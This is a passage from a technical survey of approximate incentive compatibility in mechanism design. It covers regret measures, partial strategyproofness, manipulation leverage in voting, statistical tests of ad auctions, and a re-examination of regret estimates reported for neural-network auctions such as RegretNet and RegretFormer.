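Conitzer and colleagues point out that if a participant has $m$ equally likely types, an expected ex post regret of $\varepsilon$ may guarantee only $m\varepsilon$-BIC, because one type may have a regret of $m\varepsilon$ while the others have none.

One of their examples has a single participant with 100 equally likely types. Ninety-nine of them value option A at 1 and option B at 0. The last type values A at 1.5 and B at 10. The mechanism gives A to the first ninety-nine for a price of 1 and B to the last for a price of 10, so every type gains zero from reporting honestly. The last type could pose as one of the others, get A for 1 and gain 0.5. The average regret is 0.005, and the worst type's regret is a hundred times larger. Interim and ex post regret are the same here because there are no other participants whose types could be learned, so the whole discrepancy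 comes from averaging over types.

When types are not equally likely, the factor $m$ is too small, because a type with probability $f$ can have a regret of up to $\varepsilon/f$. Conitzer and colleagues construct a mechanism with an expected regret of $\varepsilon$ in which one type has probability $\varepsilon/(2m)$ and regret $m$. With $m=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, one participant in 20,000 could gain 100 by misreporting, while the average gain is 0.01.

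If expected interim regret is $\varepsilon$, the types that could gain more than $k\varepsilon$ have a total probability of at most $1/k$, because regret is never negative. For example, if expected interim regret is 0.01 and lying costs 0.1, at least nine participants in ten have no reason to lie. The others may have a strong reason to, and they might be the bidders who matter most for revenue.

RegretNet's training targets expected ex post regret, so its reported regret is an average over types. Estimating it takes only a sample of types and a search for the best lie in each case. The worst ex post regret doesn't depend on the distribution of types, so no sample from that distribution could reveal it. Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2019) leave it out of *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility* for that reason.

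### Small compared with what

All these measures are in units of payoff, so their size depends on the payoff scale. If the values in the pay-your-report auction ran from 0 to 1,000 dollars, every figure in its column would be a thousand times larger. Researchers often avoid this problem by fixing the range of payoffs in advance. Balcan and colleagues, for example, assume payoffs lie between −1 and 1.

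A fixed range doesn't solve the problem when the number of participants changes. With $n$ bidders in the pay-your-report auction, a bidder with value $v$ who reports $r$ wins with probability $r^{n-1}$ and expects $r^{n-1}(v-r)$. The best report is $\frac{n-1}{n}v$, and the gain is

$$\frac{v^n}{n}\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)^{n-1}.$$

The type with value 1 can gain at most $\frac1n(1-\frac1n)^{n-1}$ by misreporting, which vanishes as $n$ grows. A pay-your-report auction with enough bidders therefore satisfies ε-BIC for any ε > 0, however small. But competition also reduces what bidders can earn in any auction. In the first-price equilibrium described earlier, the type with value 1 always wins and earns $\frac1n$.

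| Bidders | Best report for value 1 | Gain from lying | Equilibrium payoff | Gain as a share of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.0387 | 0.10 | 39% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.0037 | 0.01 | 37% |

The share approaches $1/e$, about 36.8%, from above. It is the same for every type, because a bidder with value $v$ earns $v^n/n$ in equilibrium. So the gain from lying becomes tiny, but it stays large compared with what the bidder earns in equilibrium.

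Dividing by the stakes therefore helps, but the choice of denominator matters. The honest payoff is a natural choice, but it is zero here. Dividing by the most a type could earn with any report gives 100% for every $n$. Dividing by the equilibrium payoff is more informative but requires finding the equilibrium first. In split-the-difference, where the honest payoff is positive, the weak seller's gain of 15 is 50% of the honest payoff of 30 and 15% of the highest possible value.

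Both the absolute and the relative gain are needed. The cost of working out a lie is an absolute amount, so a designer who relies on that cost to deter misreporting has to compare it with the absolute gain. A gain of 0.1% of the object's value is one dollar at the sale of a $1,000 painting, but a million dollars at the sale of a billion-dollar licence, which is more than enough to pay for advice on how to bid. An advertiser who works out a good lie once can use it in millions of auctions, so the relevant comparison is between the total gain and a one-time cost.

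Schummer measures the gain from misreporting in units of a good rather than in utility, so rescaling a person's utility changes nothing. In a model where two people divide fixed amounts of two goods, Schummer assumes that neither lies unless the result is better than the truthful outcome plus a little more of one of the goods. In this economy, exactly strategyproof and efficient rules always give everything to the same person. Even a tiny tolerance allows more flexible rules, and this extra flexibility does not disappear as the tolerance shrinks towards zero.

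Scale matters especially in elections, because one vote among many rarely changes the result, so any single report has small stakes. Birrell and Pass (2011), in *Approximately Strategy-Proof Voting*, show that randomized, approximately strategy-proof voting rules can approximate any deterministic rule. Their positive results apply when the permitted gain is of order $1/n$ for $n$ voters, according to *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (2014). If the gain shrinks faster than $1/n^2$, Gibbard's impossibility theorem for randomized voting rules applies again. With 1,000 voters and utilities between 0 and 1, a tolerance of 0.001 and one well below 0.000001 may both seem negligible, but they are therefore very different requirements. *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* adds that in some settings even a gain of order $1/n^2$ may be too much.

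### Limiting something other than the size of the gain

ε-BIC permits the same gain from a tiny lie as from an enormous one. Suppose a seller rounds a single buyer's report to the nearest 10 and sells the object for 30 if the result is 40 or more. A buyer with value 34.99 gets nothing by being honest. Reporting 35 gets them the object for 30 and a gain of 4.99. The rule is 5-BIC, but this buyer gains 499 times the size of the lie, and the ratio grows without limit as the true value approaches 35.

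Song (2022), in *Approximate Bayesian Implementation and Exact Maxmin Implementation*, calls a mechanism *ε-locally incentive compatible* if the gain is at most $\varepsilon$ times the size of the lie:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[g_i(r_i;t)\,\big|\,t_i\big]\le\varepsilon\,|r_i-t_i|.$$

No $\varepsilon$ makes the rounding rule satisfy this condition. The condition also partly restores the structure that exact BIC imposes on the chance of winning. ε-BIC lets this chance fall as the value rises, even from 1 to 0 between two types less than $2\varepsilon$ apart. Under the local condition, the chance can fall by at most $2\varepsilon$.

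Song suggests choosing between the two conditions according to what deters lying. If the deterrent is a fixed amount, such as an adviser's fee, ε-BIC is appropriate. If it grows with the size of the lie, as some research on why people are honest suggests, the local condition fits better. The two conditions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same mechanism. In the pay-your-report auction with $n$ bidders, a bidder who reports $r$ gains $r^{n-1}$ times the size of the lie. This multiplier can be arbitrarily close to 1 for a bidder whose value is near 1 and who understates it slightly, so the local measure is 1 for every $n$, while the ε-BIC measure falls to zero as $n$ grows.

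Song also gives a reason why participants might pass up such gains even when there is no cost of lying. Suppose they are unsure about the distribution of the others' types and judge each report by the worst distribution they consider possible. A designer can choose payments that make an honest participant's payoff independent of the others' types, so that only liars face this uncertainty. Song proves, under some regularity conditions, that an allocation rule is approximately implementable in the local sense exactly when it is perfectly implementable among people with a small amount of this uncertainty.

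Another option is to limit who has a reason to lie. In *Partial Strategyproofness*, Mennle and Seuken (2014) study the assignment of objects, such as school places, based on reported rankings and without payments. In one such mechanism, Probabilistic Serial, all participants "eat" their favourite remaining object at the same speed, and the share of an object that each participant eats is their probability of getting it.

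In Mennle and Seuken's example there are three people and three objects. Person 1 prefers $a$ to $b$ to $c$, person 2 prefers $b$ to $a$ to $c$, and person 3 prefers $b$ to $c$ to $a$. If all are honest, persons 2 and 3 finish $b$ after half a unit of time. Person 2 then joins person 1 in eating what remains of $a$, and person 1 ends up with $a$ with probability 3/4 and $c$ with probability 1/4. If person 1 claims to like $b$ best, the probabilities for $a$, $b$ and $c$ become 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. With $c$ worth nothing to person 1, honesty is at least as good as this lie if

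$$\tfrac34u(a)\;\ge\;\tfrac12u(a)+\tfrac13u(b),\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad u(b)\le\tfrac34u(a).$$

Someone who values $a$ at 100 and $b$ at 70 expects 75 from honesty and 73.33 from lying. If they valued $b$ at 90 instead, they would expect 80 from lying, which is more than they would expect from honesty.

A mechanism is *r-partially strategyproof* if honesty is a dominant strategy for everyone who values each object at most $r$ times as much as any object they like better, with their least favourite object counted as zero. Full strategyproofness is the case $r=1$. Probabilistic Serial has $r=3/4$ with three people and three objects, so an adviser can tell participants that honesty is best for them if they value each object at most three quarters as much as any object they like better. An $\varepsilon$ bound doesn't support such advice, because it doesn't identify the people who would gain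 from misreporting. Mennle and Seuken show that an $r$ close to 1 guarantees a small $\varepsilon$, but a small $\varepsilon$ does not guarantee any positive $r$.

Partial strategyproofness can also separate mechanisms that are hard to rank in other ways. In round $k$ of the classic Boston mechanism for school places, each unassigned student applies to their $k$-th choice, even if that school is already full. In a variant, unassigned students apply in each round to their best school that still has room. If priorities among students are random, only the variant is partially strategyproof.

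A designer who sees only rankings may not know even roughly how much people care. Berker, Conitzer and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?*, point out that a voter whose lie replaces their last choice with their third may gain a great deal or almost nothing, and the designer can't tell which from the ballot. They therefore measure the gain in votes. A rule's *manipulation leverage* is the number of extra copies of a voter's honest ballot needed to guarantee that voter a result at least as good as their best lie.

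With $m$ candidates and $n$ voters, Borda count, which gives candidates points according to their position on each ballot, has a leverage of $m-2$. Plurality voting has a leverage of about $n/2$, and instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, has $n-1$. In an election with four candidates and 1,001 voters, a lie can be worth 2 honest votes under Borda count, 500 under plurality and 1,000 under instant runoff. Berker and colleagues also prove that any rule that treats voters equally and lets every candidate win in some election has a leverage of at least $m-2$ for some number of voters. Carroll, who measured expected utility, likewise found that several voting systems reputed to resist manipulation are more susceptible than plurality.

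### Matching the measure to the question

Lubin and Parkes doubt that a "one size fits all" measure will emerge, partly because some people use these measures to understand existing mechanisms and others use them to design new ones. The table sorts the measures by the question a designer or reviewer needs to answer.

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Could anyone who knows only their own type gain more than lying costs them? | Worst type's interim regret (ε-BIC), in money |
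| Could anyone gain more than that if reports leak or the prior is wrong? | Worst ex post regret (ε-DSIC) |
| What share of participants have a reason to lie? | The distribution of interim regret over types, or a bound on that share from its average |
| Is a learned mechanism becoming more truthful during training? | Expected ex post regret |
| Is the incentive still large relative to what people earn as the market grows? | Interim regret divided by the equilibrium payoff |
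| Will people adjust their reports slightly? | Gain per unit of the lie (ε-local incentive compatibility) |
| Whom can an adviser tell to be honest? | Partial strategyproofness |
| How manipulable is a voting rule when nobody knows the voters' utilities? | Manipulation leverage |

Real situations often lie between two rows. Suppose the mediator who runs the 5/6 plan promises confidentiality, but a weak seller learns the buyer's report with probability $q$. Lying gains the seller nothing without the report and 8.33 on average with it, so the possibility of a leak is worth $8.33q$ to the seller. If one conversation in ten leaks, that is 83 cents, and a mediator who thinks sellers would lie for 50 cents has to protect the reports better or change the plan.

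## Estimating the gain from misreporting in a given mechanism

In the split-the-difference plan, each trader has only one possible lie, so the gain of 15 is easy to calculate by hand. But a bidder for ten items who can report any of a thousand values for each has $10^{30}$ possible reports. No computer can try them all, so reviewers of such mechanisms have to estimate the gain from misreporting. How they can do this depends on whether they know the rules, can sample people's types, and can see more than the results of their own reports.

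### Why a search understates regret

Suppose a reviewer knows everyone's type and tries a set $S$ of misreports for participant $i$. Then

$$\max_{r_i\in S}g_i(r_i;t)\;\le\;\max_{r_i}g_i(r_i;t)=R_i(t).$$

The participant could tell any lie in $S$, so the best gain found is a lower bound on ex post regret. Trying more lies can raise the bound, but only a search that covers every report can show that the bound has reached the true regret. If the measured regret is 0.001, the best lie may gain the participant 0.001 or 0.5. Averaging over a sample of types adds sampling error in either direction. A larger sample reduces that error, but not the error from lies the search missed.

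Some rules also make the best lie hard to find. Under the rounding rule from the previous section, a buyer with value 34.99 gains 4.99 by reporting 35, but earns nothing by reporting 34.98 or the true value. Many programs search by changing a report slightly in whichever direction raises the payoff. Here the payoff is flat on both sides of the jump, so such a program never moves from its starting report.

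### Known rules and sampled types

Balcan and colleagues consider a reviewer who can run the rules on any reports and has $N$ samples of the other participants' types. The reviewer chooses a grid $G$ of types and computes

$$\hat\gamma=\max_{t_i,\,r_i\in G}\;\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}g_i\big(r_i;(t_i,t_{-i}^{(j)})\big),$$

then takes the largest result over all participants. This estimates the worst type's interim regret, the $\varepsilon$ in ε-BIC.

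Searching over a grid of reports can miss the most profitable misreport. Balcan and colleagues give an example of a first-price auction in which a bidder with value 1 faces one honest rival. If the four sampled rival values are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the best misreport gains 0.30, but the best one on a grid of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 gains only 0.25. In their other example, all four samples lie between 0.775 and 0.85, so a report just above 0.85 always wins and gains about 0.15. On the same grid, 0.75 never wins and 1 leaves no profit, so the estimated gain is zero.

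The second case goes wrong because the payoff jumps wherever a report overtakes a sampled rival, and all the jumps fall between two grid points. Balcan and colleagues therefore require the jumps to be *dispersed*. Suppose every type lies within $w$ of a grid point, no more than $k$ of the $N$ samples cause a jump within $w$ of any one point, and payoffs lie between −1 and 1 and change at a rate of at most $L$ between jumps. With probability at least $1-2\delta$, the true gain is then at most

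$$\hat\gamma+4Lw+\frac{8k}{N}+2\sqrt{\frac{2d}{N}\ln\frac{eN}{d}}+2\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}}.$$

The first two added terms cover the gaps in the grid, and the last two cover sampling error. The pseudo-dimension $d$ measures how varied the payoff functions are and is 2 for a first-price auction with one item. Because the formula adds a margin for everything the grid could have missed, it gives an upper bound, which a search alone cannot do.

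The margin can be large. In the pay-your-report auction with two uniform bidders, the true gain is 0.25. With 10,000 samples and $\delta=0.05$, the two sampling terms add up to 0.153, and a grid with $w=0.001$ adds about 0.03. A million samples and a finer grid reduce the total to about 0.02. The actual error is usually much smaller than the margin. With 10,000 samples, the gain measured at the best misreport has a standard error of only 0.0025. The margin is larger because it has to hold for all pairs of true and reported types at once.

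It also requires the types to be independent, with probability densities that never exceed some number $\kappa$. The density bound prevents the samples from bunching as they did in the second example. The margin then shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, up to logarithmic factors, so halving it takes about four times as many samples. The constant of proportionality depends on the auction.

| Auction with $n$ bidders | Order of the margin |
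|---|---|
| First-price, one item | $(n+\kappa^{-1})/\sqrt N$ |
| Generalised second-price (search engines use variants of it to sell ad slots) | $(n^{3/2}+\kappa^{-1})/\sqrt N$ |
| $m$ identical units, with winners paying either their own bids or one common price | $(nm^2+\kappa^{-1})/\sqrt N$ |
| First-price with bids on every bundle of $\ell$ items | $\big((n+1)^{2\ell}\sqrt{\ell}+\kappa^{-1}\big)/\sqrt N$ |

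In the last row, $(n+1)^{2\ell}$ is already 65,536 with three bidders and four items. Even if the hidden constants are around 1, the reviewer needs more than ten billion samples before the guarantee is informative. Balcan and colleagues also prove a bound for correlated types, but only on the gain averaged over a participant's own types.

The samples must be of types, and past bids are a poor substitute if the mechanism was not truthful. In equilibrium, the two bidders in the pay-your-report auction bid half their values. A reviewer who mistook these bids for values would conclude that values run from 0 to 1/2 and estimate a gain of 1/8 instead of 1/4.

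### Experiments by a bidder who cannot see the rules

Advertisers who bid for space on websites usually don't know the auction rules or their rivals' types. Several companies may run auctions one after another, each with its own code. An auction that would be truthful by itself may not be truthful if its winner has to compete again on the publisher's site, or if the publisher sets the reserve price at half the highest bid.

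Feng, Schrijvers and Sodomka (2019), in *Online Learning for Measuring Incentive Compatibility in Ad Auctions*, show how such a bidder can estimate the gain from experiments. For each bid $b$, the bidder records how often it wins, $g(b)$, and the average payment, $p(b)$. A bidder with value $v$ then gains

$$\big[v\,g(b)-p(b)\big]-\big[v\,g(v)-p(v)\big]$$

by bidding $b$ instead of $v$. The value enters only as a multiplier, so the same records can be used for every value.

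Estimating the gain from observed bids measures it against what rivals actually bid, while ε-BIC assumes honest rivals. The two gains can differ a lot. In the pay-your-report auction, a bidder with value 1 gains 1/4 by misreporting against an honest rival, but 1/2 if the rival bids half their value, as in equilibrium. The second number is how much an advertiser can gain by bidding strategically today, but a reviewer needs the first to judge whether honesty is close to an equilibrium.

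Each experiment costs money, and spreading auctions evenly over a thousand possible bids would waste most of them. Feng and colleagues treat the choice of test bids as a *bandit problem*, in which someone chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs and learns only about the options they try. At each step the bidder enters $n$ auctions and divides them at random into $m+1$ equal blocks. In one block they bid their true value, and in each of the others they try a different test bid. To choose the test bids for step $t$, they give every possible bid the score

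$$v\,\hat g(b)-\hat p(b)+2U\sqrt{\frac{2(m+1)\ln t}{n\,n_b}}$$

and pick the $m$ highest. Here $\hat g$ and $\hat p$ are the averages so far, $U$ is a bound on the payoff, and $n_b$ is the number of steps that have used $b$. The square root is an allowance for uncertainty. A bid gets a high score if it has done well or if the bidder has rarely tried it.

At every step, the estimated gain is the payoff of the best test block minus that of the honest block. If there are $|B|$ possible bids, the average error after $T$ steps is at most of order

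$$\frac{|B|}{T}\left(\frac{\ln T}{n}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln T}{n}}\right).$$

An advertising platform may want to know the largest gain from misreporting over all possible values, so that it can vouch for the auction to every client. Feng and colleagues adapt the method to this case by scoring pairs of values and bids, which replaces $\ln T$ with $|B|\ln T$ inside the brackets.

They simulated generalised second-price auctions with five ad slots, 20 rivals and 1,000 possible bids. With 1,024 auctions per step, eight blocks gave the smallest error for a bidder with a known value of 9.5, and four were best for finding the worst value. More blocks let the bidder try more bids at once but make each average noisier, and the largest of several noisy averages tends to be too high.

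### Auctions that use past bids

Feng and colleagues assume that every auction comes from the same distribution whatever the bidder has done before. The assumption fails if a seller uses a buyer's bids to set that buyer's future reserve prices. Even if each auction is a standard second-price auction, bidding less now reduces what the buyer pays later.

*Testing Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions* (2018) develops tests for this, in which a buyer changes some bids slightly and observes the effect on costs. Several obvious experiments are flawed. Adding a fixed amount to every bid, for example, can lower the reserve. Suppose that 60% of a buyer's bids are 1 dollar and 40% are 3 dollars. A seller who wants the most revenue from this buyer sets a reserve of 3, which earns 1.20 per auction, instead of 1, which earns 1. If the buyer adds a dollar to every bid, the bids become 2 and 4,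 and the best reserve is now 2, which earns 2, while a reserve of 4 earns only 1.60. The buyer would wrongly conclude that the auction rewards higher bids with lower prices. Multiplying every bid by the same factor avoids this, because the best reserve then rises by that factor too.

It also matters which bids the buyer changes. A seller may, for example, compute a separate reserve price for each website. If the buyer raises a random half of the bids on every site, each reserve reflects the mixture, so raised and unraised bids face the same prices. The experiment then shows no difference even though the seller is using the bids to set reserves. The buyer instead has to raise all the bids on some sites and none on others, which requires guessing how the seller divides the traffic. Munoz Medina, Lahaie and colleagues, in *Statistical Tests of Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions*,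 add that other business rules on reserve prices can hide the effect, though the researchers were able to detect it in real auction data at reasonable cost.

A buyer who cares about the future must also weigh a saving next month against a profit today, and the seller can hardly know how each buyer does this. *Testing Dynamic Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions* (2019) therefore asks when honesty is optimal at every discount rate. This requires that each auction be truthful by itself and that an honest bidder's expected payoff today not depend on past bids. Buyers can test both conditions with simultaneous experiments on the same auctions.

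The gain from the best lie is hard to define in a long series of auctions, let alone compute. *A Data-Driven Metric of Incentive Compatibility* (2020) proposes a substitute that needs only simulations. Deng, Lahaie and colleagues (2021), in *Revenue-Incentive Tradeoffs in Dynamic Reserve Pricing*, explain it through Myerson's condition that an honest bidder's payoff $U(v)$ rises with the value at a rate equal to the chance of winning, $x(v)$. The metric is

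$$\lim_{\alpha\to0}\frac{\mathbb E\big[U((1+\alpha)v)\big]-\mathbb E\big[U((1-\alpha)v)\big]}{2\alpha\,\mathbb E[v\,x(v)]}.$$

The metric equals 1 for a truthful auction and 0 for a first-price auction, where honest bidders earn nothing. If the winner pays halfway between the two highest bids, honest bidders earn half of what they would in a second-price auction, so the metric is 1/2. When the metric is below 1, buyers gain by scaling all their bids down a little.

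The metric can also include the effect of current bids on later reserve prices. For a large class of pricing policies, Deng and colleagues show that it then equals 1 minus the ratio of the next stage's revenue from the reserve to the expected value of what the buyer wins now. For example, suppose a single buyer has values uniform between 0 and 1 and faces no reserve at first, then the reserve that maximises revenue given the earlier bids. That reserve is 1/2 and earns 1/4, while the buyer's expected value in the first stage is 1/2, so the metric is 1/2. Although each auction is truthful on its own, the two together get the same score as an auction that charges the average of the two highest bids.

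The metric measures how strongly an auction pushes buyers to shade their bids, but not how much money is at stake. It is zero in the pay-your-report auction for any number of bidders, even though the gain from lying there shrinks towards zero as bidders are added. It is also an average over values, so some types' incentive to overbid can cancel others' incentive to underbid.

### Training an auction towards low regret

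The designer of a learned auction can run it on any reports and sample as many types as they like, but finding a bidder's most profitable misreport is difficult. RegretNet, which *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* introduced in 2017, uses two neural networks. One takes the bids and outputs each bidder's probability of getting each item, with a final step that keeps the probabilities for any item from adding up to more than one. The other outputs a fraction between 0 and 1 for each bidder, who pays that fraction of the reported value of their expected allocation. An honest bidder therefore never expects to pay more than their expected allocation is worth to them, whatever the network learns.

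Nothing similar guarantees honesty. Training has to produce it by maximising revenue on sampled types while pushing the expected ex post regret towards zero. RegretNet's training uses an *augmented Lagrangian*, a standard way to turn constraints into penalties. With $w$ for the networks' adjustable parameters and $\hat R_i(w)$ for bidder $i$'s average regret in the sample, the quantity to minimise has the form

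$$-\text{revenue}(w)+\sum_i\lambda_i\,\hat R_i(w)+\frac{\rho}{2}\sum_i\hat R_i(w)^2.$$

The multiplier $\lambda_i$ penalizes bidder $i$'s regret. The procedure periodically adds $\rho\hat R_i(w)$ to $\lambda_i$, so the penalty keeps rising until the regret is close to zero.

Each $\hat R_i(w)$ contains a maximum over misreports, so training consists of two nested searches. The inner one takes a list of sampled types, starts from some misreport $r_i$ for one bidder, and repeatedly moves it a small step in the direction that raises the bidder's payoff fastest:

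$$r_i\leftarrow r_i+\gamma\,\nabla_{r_i}u_i .$$

The outer search then adjusts $w$ to raise revenue and make the lies found by the inner search less profitable.

RegretNet scales much better than linear programming. With two bidders, three items and five possible values per item, the linear program took 69 hours, while RegretNet found an auction with lower regret in just over nine. The linear program has some regret because it requires truthful reporting to be optimal only on its grid of values. RegretNet also came close to nearly all the optimal multi-item auctions that theorists had worked out, and it handled five bidders and ten items, where no optimal auction is known.

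*Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* also proves that low regret on the training sample implies low regret on new types from the same distribution, up to a margin that shrinks as the sample grows. The theorem defines regret using the true maximum over misreports. If the inner search misses the best misreport, the computed sample regret is too low, and the theorem does not account for this error.

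### The 2026 re-examination

Later learned auctions include ALGnet, which is trained as a game between an auctioneer and a misreporter; RegretFormer, which uses the attention layers found in language models; and CITransNet, which also takes in information about the bidders and items. *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) checked whether the regrets reported for these auctions were right.

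All four evaluations used gradient search, but with very different settings.

| Auction | Step size $\gamma$ | Random starting points | Steps from each |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 0.1 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| ALGnet | 0.001 | 300 | 300 |
| RegretFormer | 0.1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| CITransNet | 0.001 | 100 | 200 |

You et al. measured the regret of trained versions of the first three, for three bidders and ten items with values uniform between 0 and 1, testing each version with all three groups' settings.

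| Auction | RegretNet's settings | ALGnet's settings | RegretFormer's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 0.00162 | 0.00040 | 0.00155 |
| ALGnet | 0.00478 | 0.00156 | 0.00389 |
| RegretFormer | 0.01059 | 0.14402 | 0.00517 |

RegretFormer's regret is 0.00517 when measured with its own settings and 0.144 with ALGnet's, 28 times as much. No column is reliable for every auction. ALGnet's settings give the lowest estimates for RegretNet and for ALGnet itself, but by far the highest for RegretFormer. RegretNet's search, with 1,000 starting points and 2,000 steps from each, misses more than 90% of the regret that ALGnet's search finds in RegretFormer with smaller steps. Each estimate is only a lower bound on the true regret, so the largest of the three in each row is the best.

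For ALGnet, the main problem was stopping too early. With its 300 starting points and step size fixed, You and colleagues varied the number of steps.

| Steps | Measured regret |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00014 |
| 300 (default) | 0.00156 |
| 500 | 0.00389 |
| 1,000 | 0.00463 |
| 2,000 | 0.00467 |

The default gives about a third of the value at which the estimate levels off. With 1,000 starting points, it levels off slightly higher, at 0.00478. Thorough searches are slow. For five bidders and ten items, the longest search took 217 hours and found 0.00524, while a three-hour search found 0.00015.

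You and colleagues propose a cheaper check. Let $R_{i,j}$ be the most bidder $i$ can gain by misreporting their value for item $j$ alone. Since this is one kind of lie among many,

$$R_i\;\ge\;\max_j R_{i,j}.$$

With 1,000 grid values per item, computing the right-hand side takes 10,000 trials for ten items instead of $10^{30}$. For ALGnet with three bidders and ten items, this lower bound is 0.00217, which is higher than the reported regret of 0.00156, so the original search had missed even some misreports of a single item's value.

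They also add up the single-item gains, $\sum_jR_{i,j}$, as a quick approximation. In the small cases they could check exhaustively, the sum equaled or somewhat exceeded the true regret. But the sum can also be less than the true regret. Suppose an auction gives a discount only to bidders who report low values for two particular items. Lying about either item alone gains nothing, so the sum is zero, but lying about both is profitable.

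Their main remedy uses the single-item lies as starting points for gradient search. One start combines the best lie for each item. With ten items, ten more starts each use one of these lies and report the other values truthfully. For RegretFormer they add 240 starts, made up of random reports and random variations on the truth and on the combined lie. With five bidders and two items, this took 0.15 hours and found a gain of 0.00038, while an exhaustive search took 86 hours and found 0.00039. With five bidders and ten items, it matched the exhaustive search in 1.2 hours instead of 217. You et al. then remeasured the trained auctions.

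| Auction | Bidders, items | Regret, original search | Regret, guided search | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 3, 10 | 0.00162 | 0.00162 | 5.54 |
| ALGnet | 3, 10 | 0.00156 | 0.00473 | 5.55 |
| RegretFormer | 3, 10 | 0.00517 | 0.36580 | 6.18 |
| RegretFormer | 2, 2 | 0.00059 | 0.02165 | 0.902 |
| RegretFormer, stricter regret target | 2, 2 | 0.00004 | 0.01831 | 0.862 |

RegretNet's figures are reliable, although its 0.908 for two bidders and two items came from a different training run. The version that You and colleagues tested earned 0.878, with a regret of 0.00026. ALGnet seemed slightly more truthful than RegretNet for the same revenue, but its regret is almost three times as large. In the largest RegretFormer auction, the gain from lying equals 6% of revenue, so its 6.18 is weak evidence of what it would earn from real bidders. In the last row, the regret is more than 400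 times the original figure. When CITransNet was tested on values from a different distribution, its regret with three bidders and ten items rose from 0.00024 to 0.00482.

RegretFormer's revenue of 0.902 with two bidders and two items was already a warning sign, because it exceeds Jiang, Parkes and Wang's upper bound of 0.892 for any DSIC auction. Comparing revenue with such a bound does not require searching for profitable misreports.

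Good evidence supports the guided search where exhaustive search is possible. For ten items, You and colleagues can compare it only with other gradient searches, and RegretFormer shows that these can be far off. Its largest estimated gain rose from 0.005 to 0.144 to 0.366 as the searches improved, and no proof rules out a gain above 0.366.

### Proof for very small networks

For some auctions, a solver can prove that no misreport is profitable instead of searching for one. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (Guo, Liu and Conitzer, 2026) studies deterministic single-item auctions. Myerson's formula fixes the payments once the allocation rule is known, so the solver only needs to check that a winner who raises their bid still wins.

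Guo and colleagues use networks whose units output either zero or a linear function of their inputs, so they can write the check as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The solver looks for a bidder who wins with one bid but loses with a higher one while the other bids stay the same. It searches all bids between 0 and 1, not just those on a grid. It either finds such a case, which the designers can use to correct the network, or proves that none exists, in which case the regret is exactly zero.

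The method works only for tiny networks. Guo and colleagues suggest auditing other mechanisms by training a small network to imitate them and verifying the network, but the proof then covers only the imitation. When Guo and colleagues trained networks on allocation rules that were not truthful, the resulting networks were often truthful, because a small network smooths over fine violations. An audit of this kind would miss those violations.

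### Counting violations

A reviewer can ask how many outcomes would have to change before no lie gained anything, instead of how much a lie can gain. *On testing the incentive compatibility of single-parameter allocation mechanisms* (Milionis and Pires, 2026) defines a mechanism's distance from truthfulness as the smallest share of report lists at which its outcome would have to change to make it dominant-strategy incentive compatible (DSIC). The paper assumes that each type is a single number and that reports are whole numbers from 0 to $m$. A mechanism is *ε-far* from truthful if this share is at least $\varepsilon$, so $\varepsilon$ here is a proportion, not an amount of money.

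Their approach comes from property testing, a branch of computer science concerned with how few entries of a huge table one has to read to tell whether it has some property or is far from having it. To test an allocation rule, the reviewer picks a participant at random, fixes random reports for the others, and draws a pair of reports for the participant from a particular distribution. The reviewer rejects the rule if the lower report gets more than the higher one, which violates Myerson's condition and so never happens with a truthful rule.

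The number of repetitions follows from two facts. If the rule is ε-far from truthful, then fixing the others' reports at random leaves a one-participant rule that is on average at least $\varepsilon/n$-far from truthful. A pair of reports reveals a violation in such a rule with probability at least proportional to its distance from truthfulness divided by $\log m$. Each round therefore detects a violation with probability at least $\varepsilon/(Cn\log m)$ for some constant $C$, and $2Cn\log(m)/\varepsilon$ rounds miss every violation with probability at most $e^{-2}$, about 14%. The reviewer has to run the mechanism $n/\varepsilon$ times, up to constant and logarithmic factors. Milionis and Pires prove that no test can do substantially better, even one that chooses each query based on earlier answers and sometimes rejects a truthful rule.

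The same result shows why a reviewer can't expect to find an isolated violation. With $n$ participants who each report 0 or 1, there are $2^n$ lists of reports. A rule that goes wrong at only one of them has a distance of about $2^{-n}$, so detecting the violation takes on the order of $2^n$ queries. The rule gives the same answers as a truthful one on every other list, so the reviewer has no clue where to look. With 30 participants, there are more than a billion lists.

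Checking payments as well takes about as many queries, but the known test with the fewest queries has a running time that grows exponentially with $m$. Another test runs in polynomial time but uses more queries when participants can receive many different amounts. For a single item, the difference in queries is only logarithmic. Both tests measure distance under the actual distribution of reports, which the reviewer must be able to sample. The reviewer must also be able to set everyone's reports, so a bidder who controls only their own bid cannot run these tests.

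A mechanism's distance from a truthful one can be tiny even when the gain from lying is large. Suppose two bidders make whole-dollar bids from 0 to 100 in a second-price auction that mistakenly pays the first bidder 1,000 dollars if the first bids 60 and the second bids 40. Correcting that one outcome out of 10,201 makes the auction truthful, so its distance is about 0.0001 if all pairs of bids are equally likely. But a first bidder who knows that the rival has bid 40 can gain about 1,000 dollars by bidding 60.

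A mechanism can also offer little gain from misreporting and still be far from any DSIC mechanism. If the winner pays the second-highest bid plus 0.1% of the difference between the two bids, nobody can gain more than 10 cents by lying. However, in a DSIC auction a winner's price cannot change with their own bid, and here it always does. For each bid by the loser, at most one of the winner's possible bids can keep its price, so at least 98% of the outcomes would have to change to make the auction DSIC. Milionis and Pires leave open how to test for a small gain with so few queries.

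## Converting a nearly truthful mechanism into an exactly truthful one

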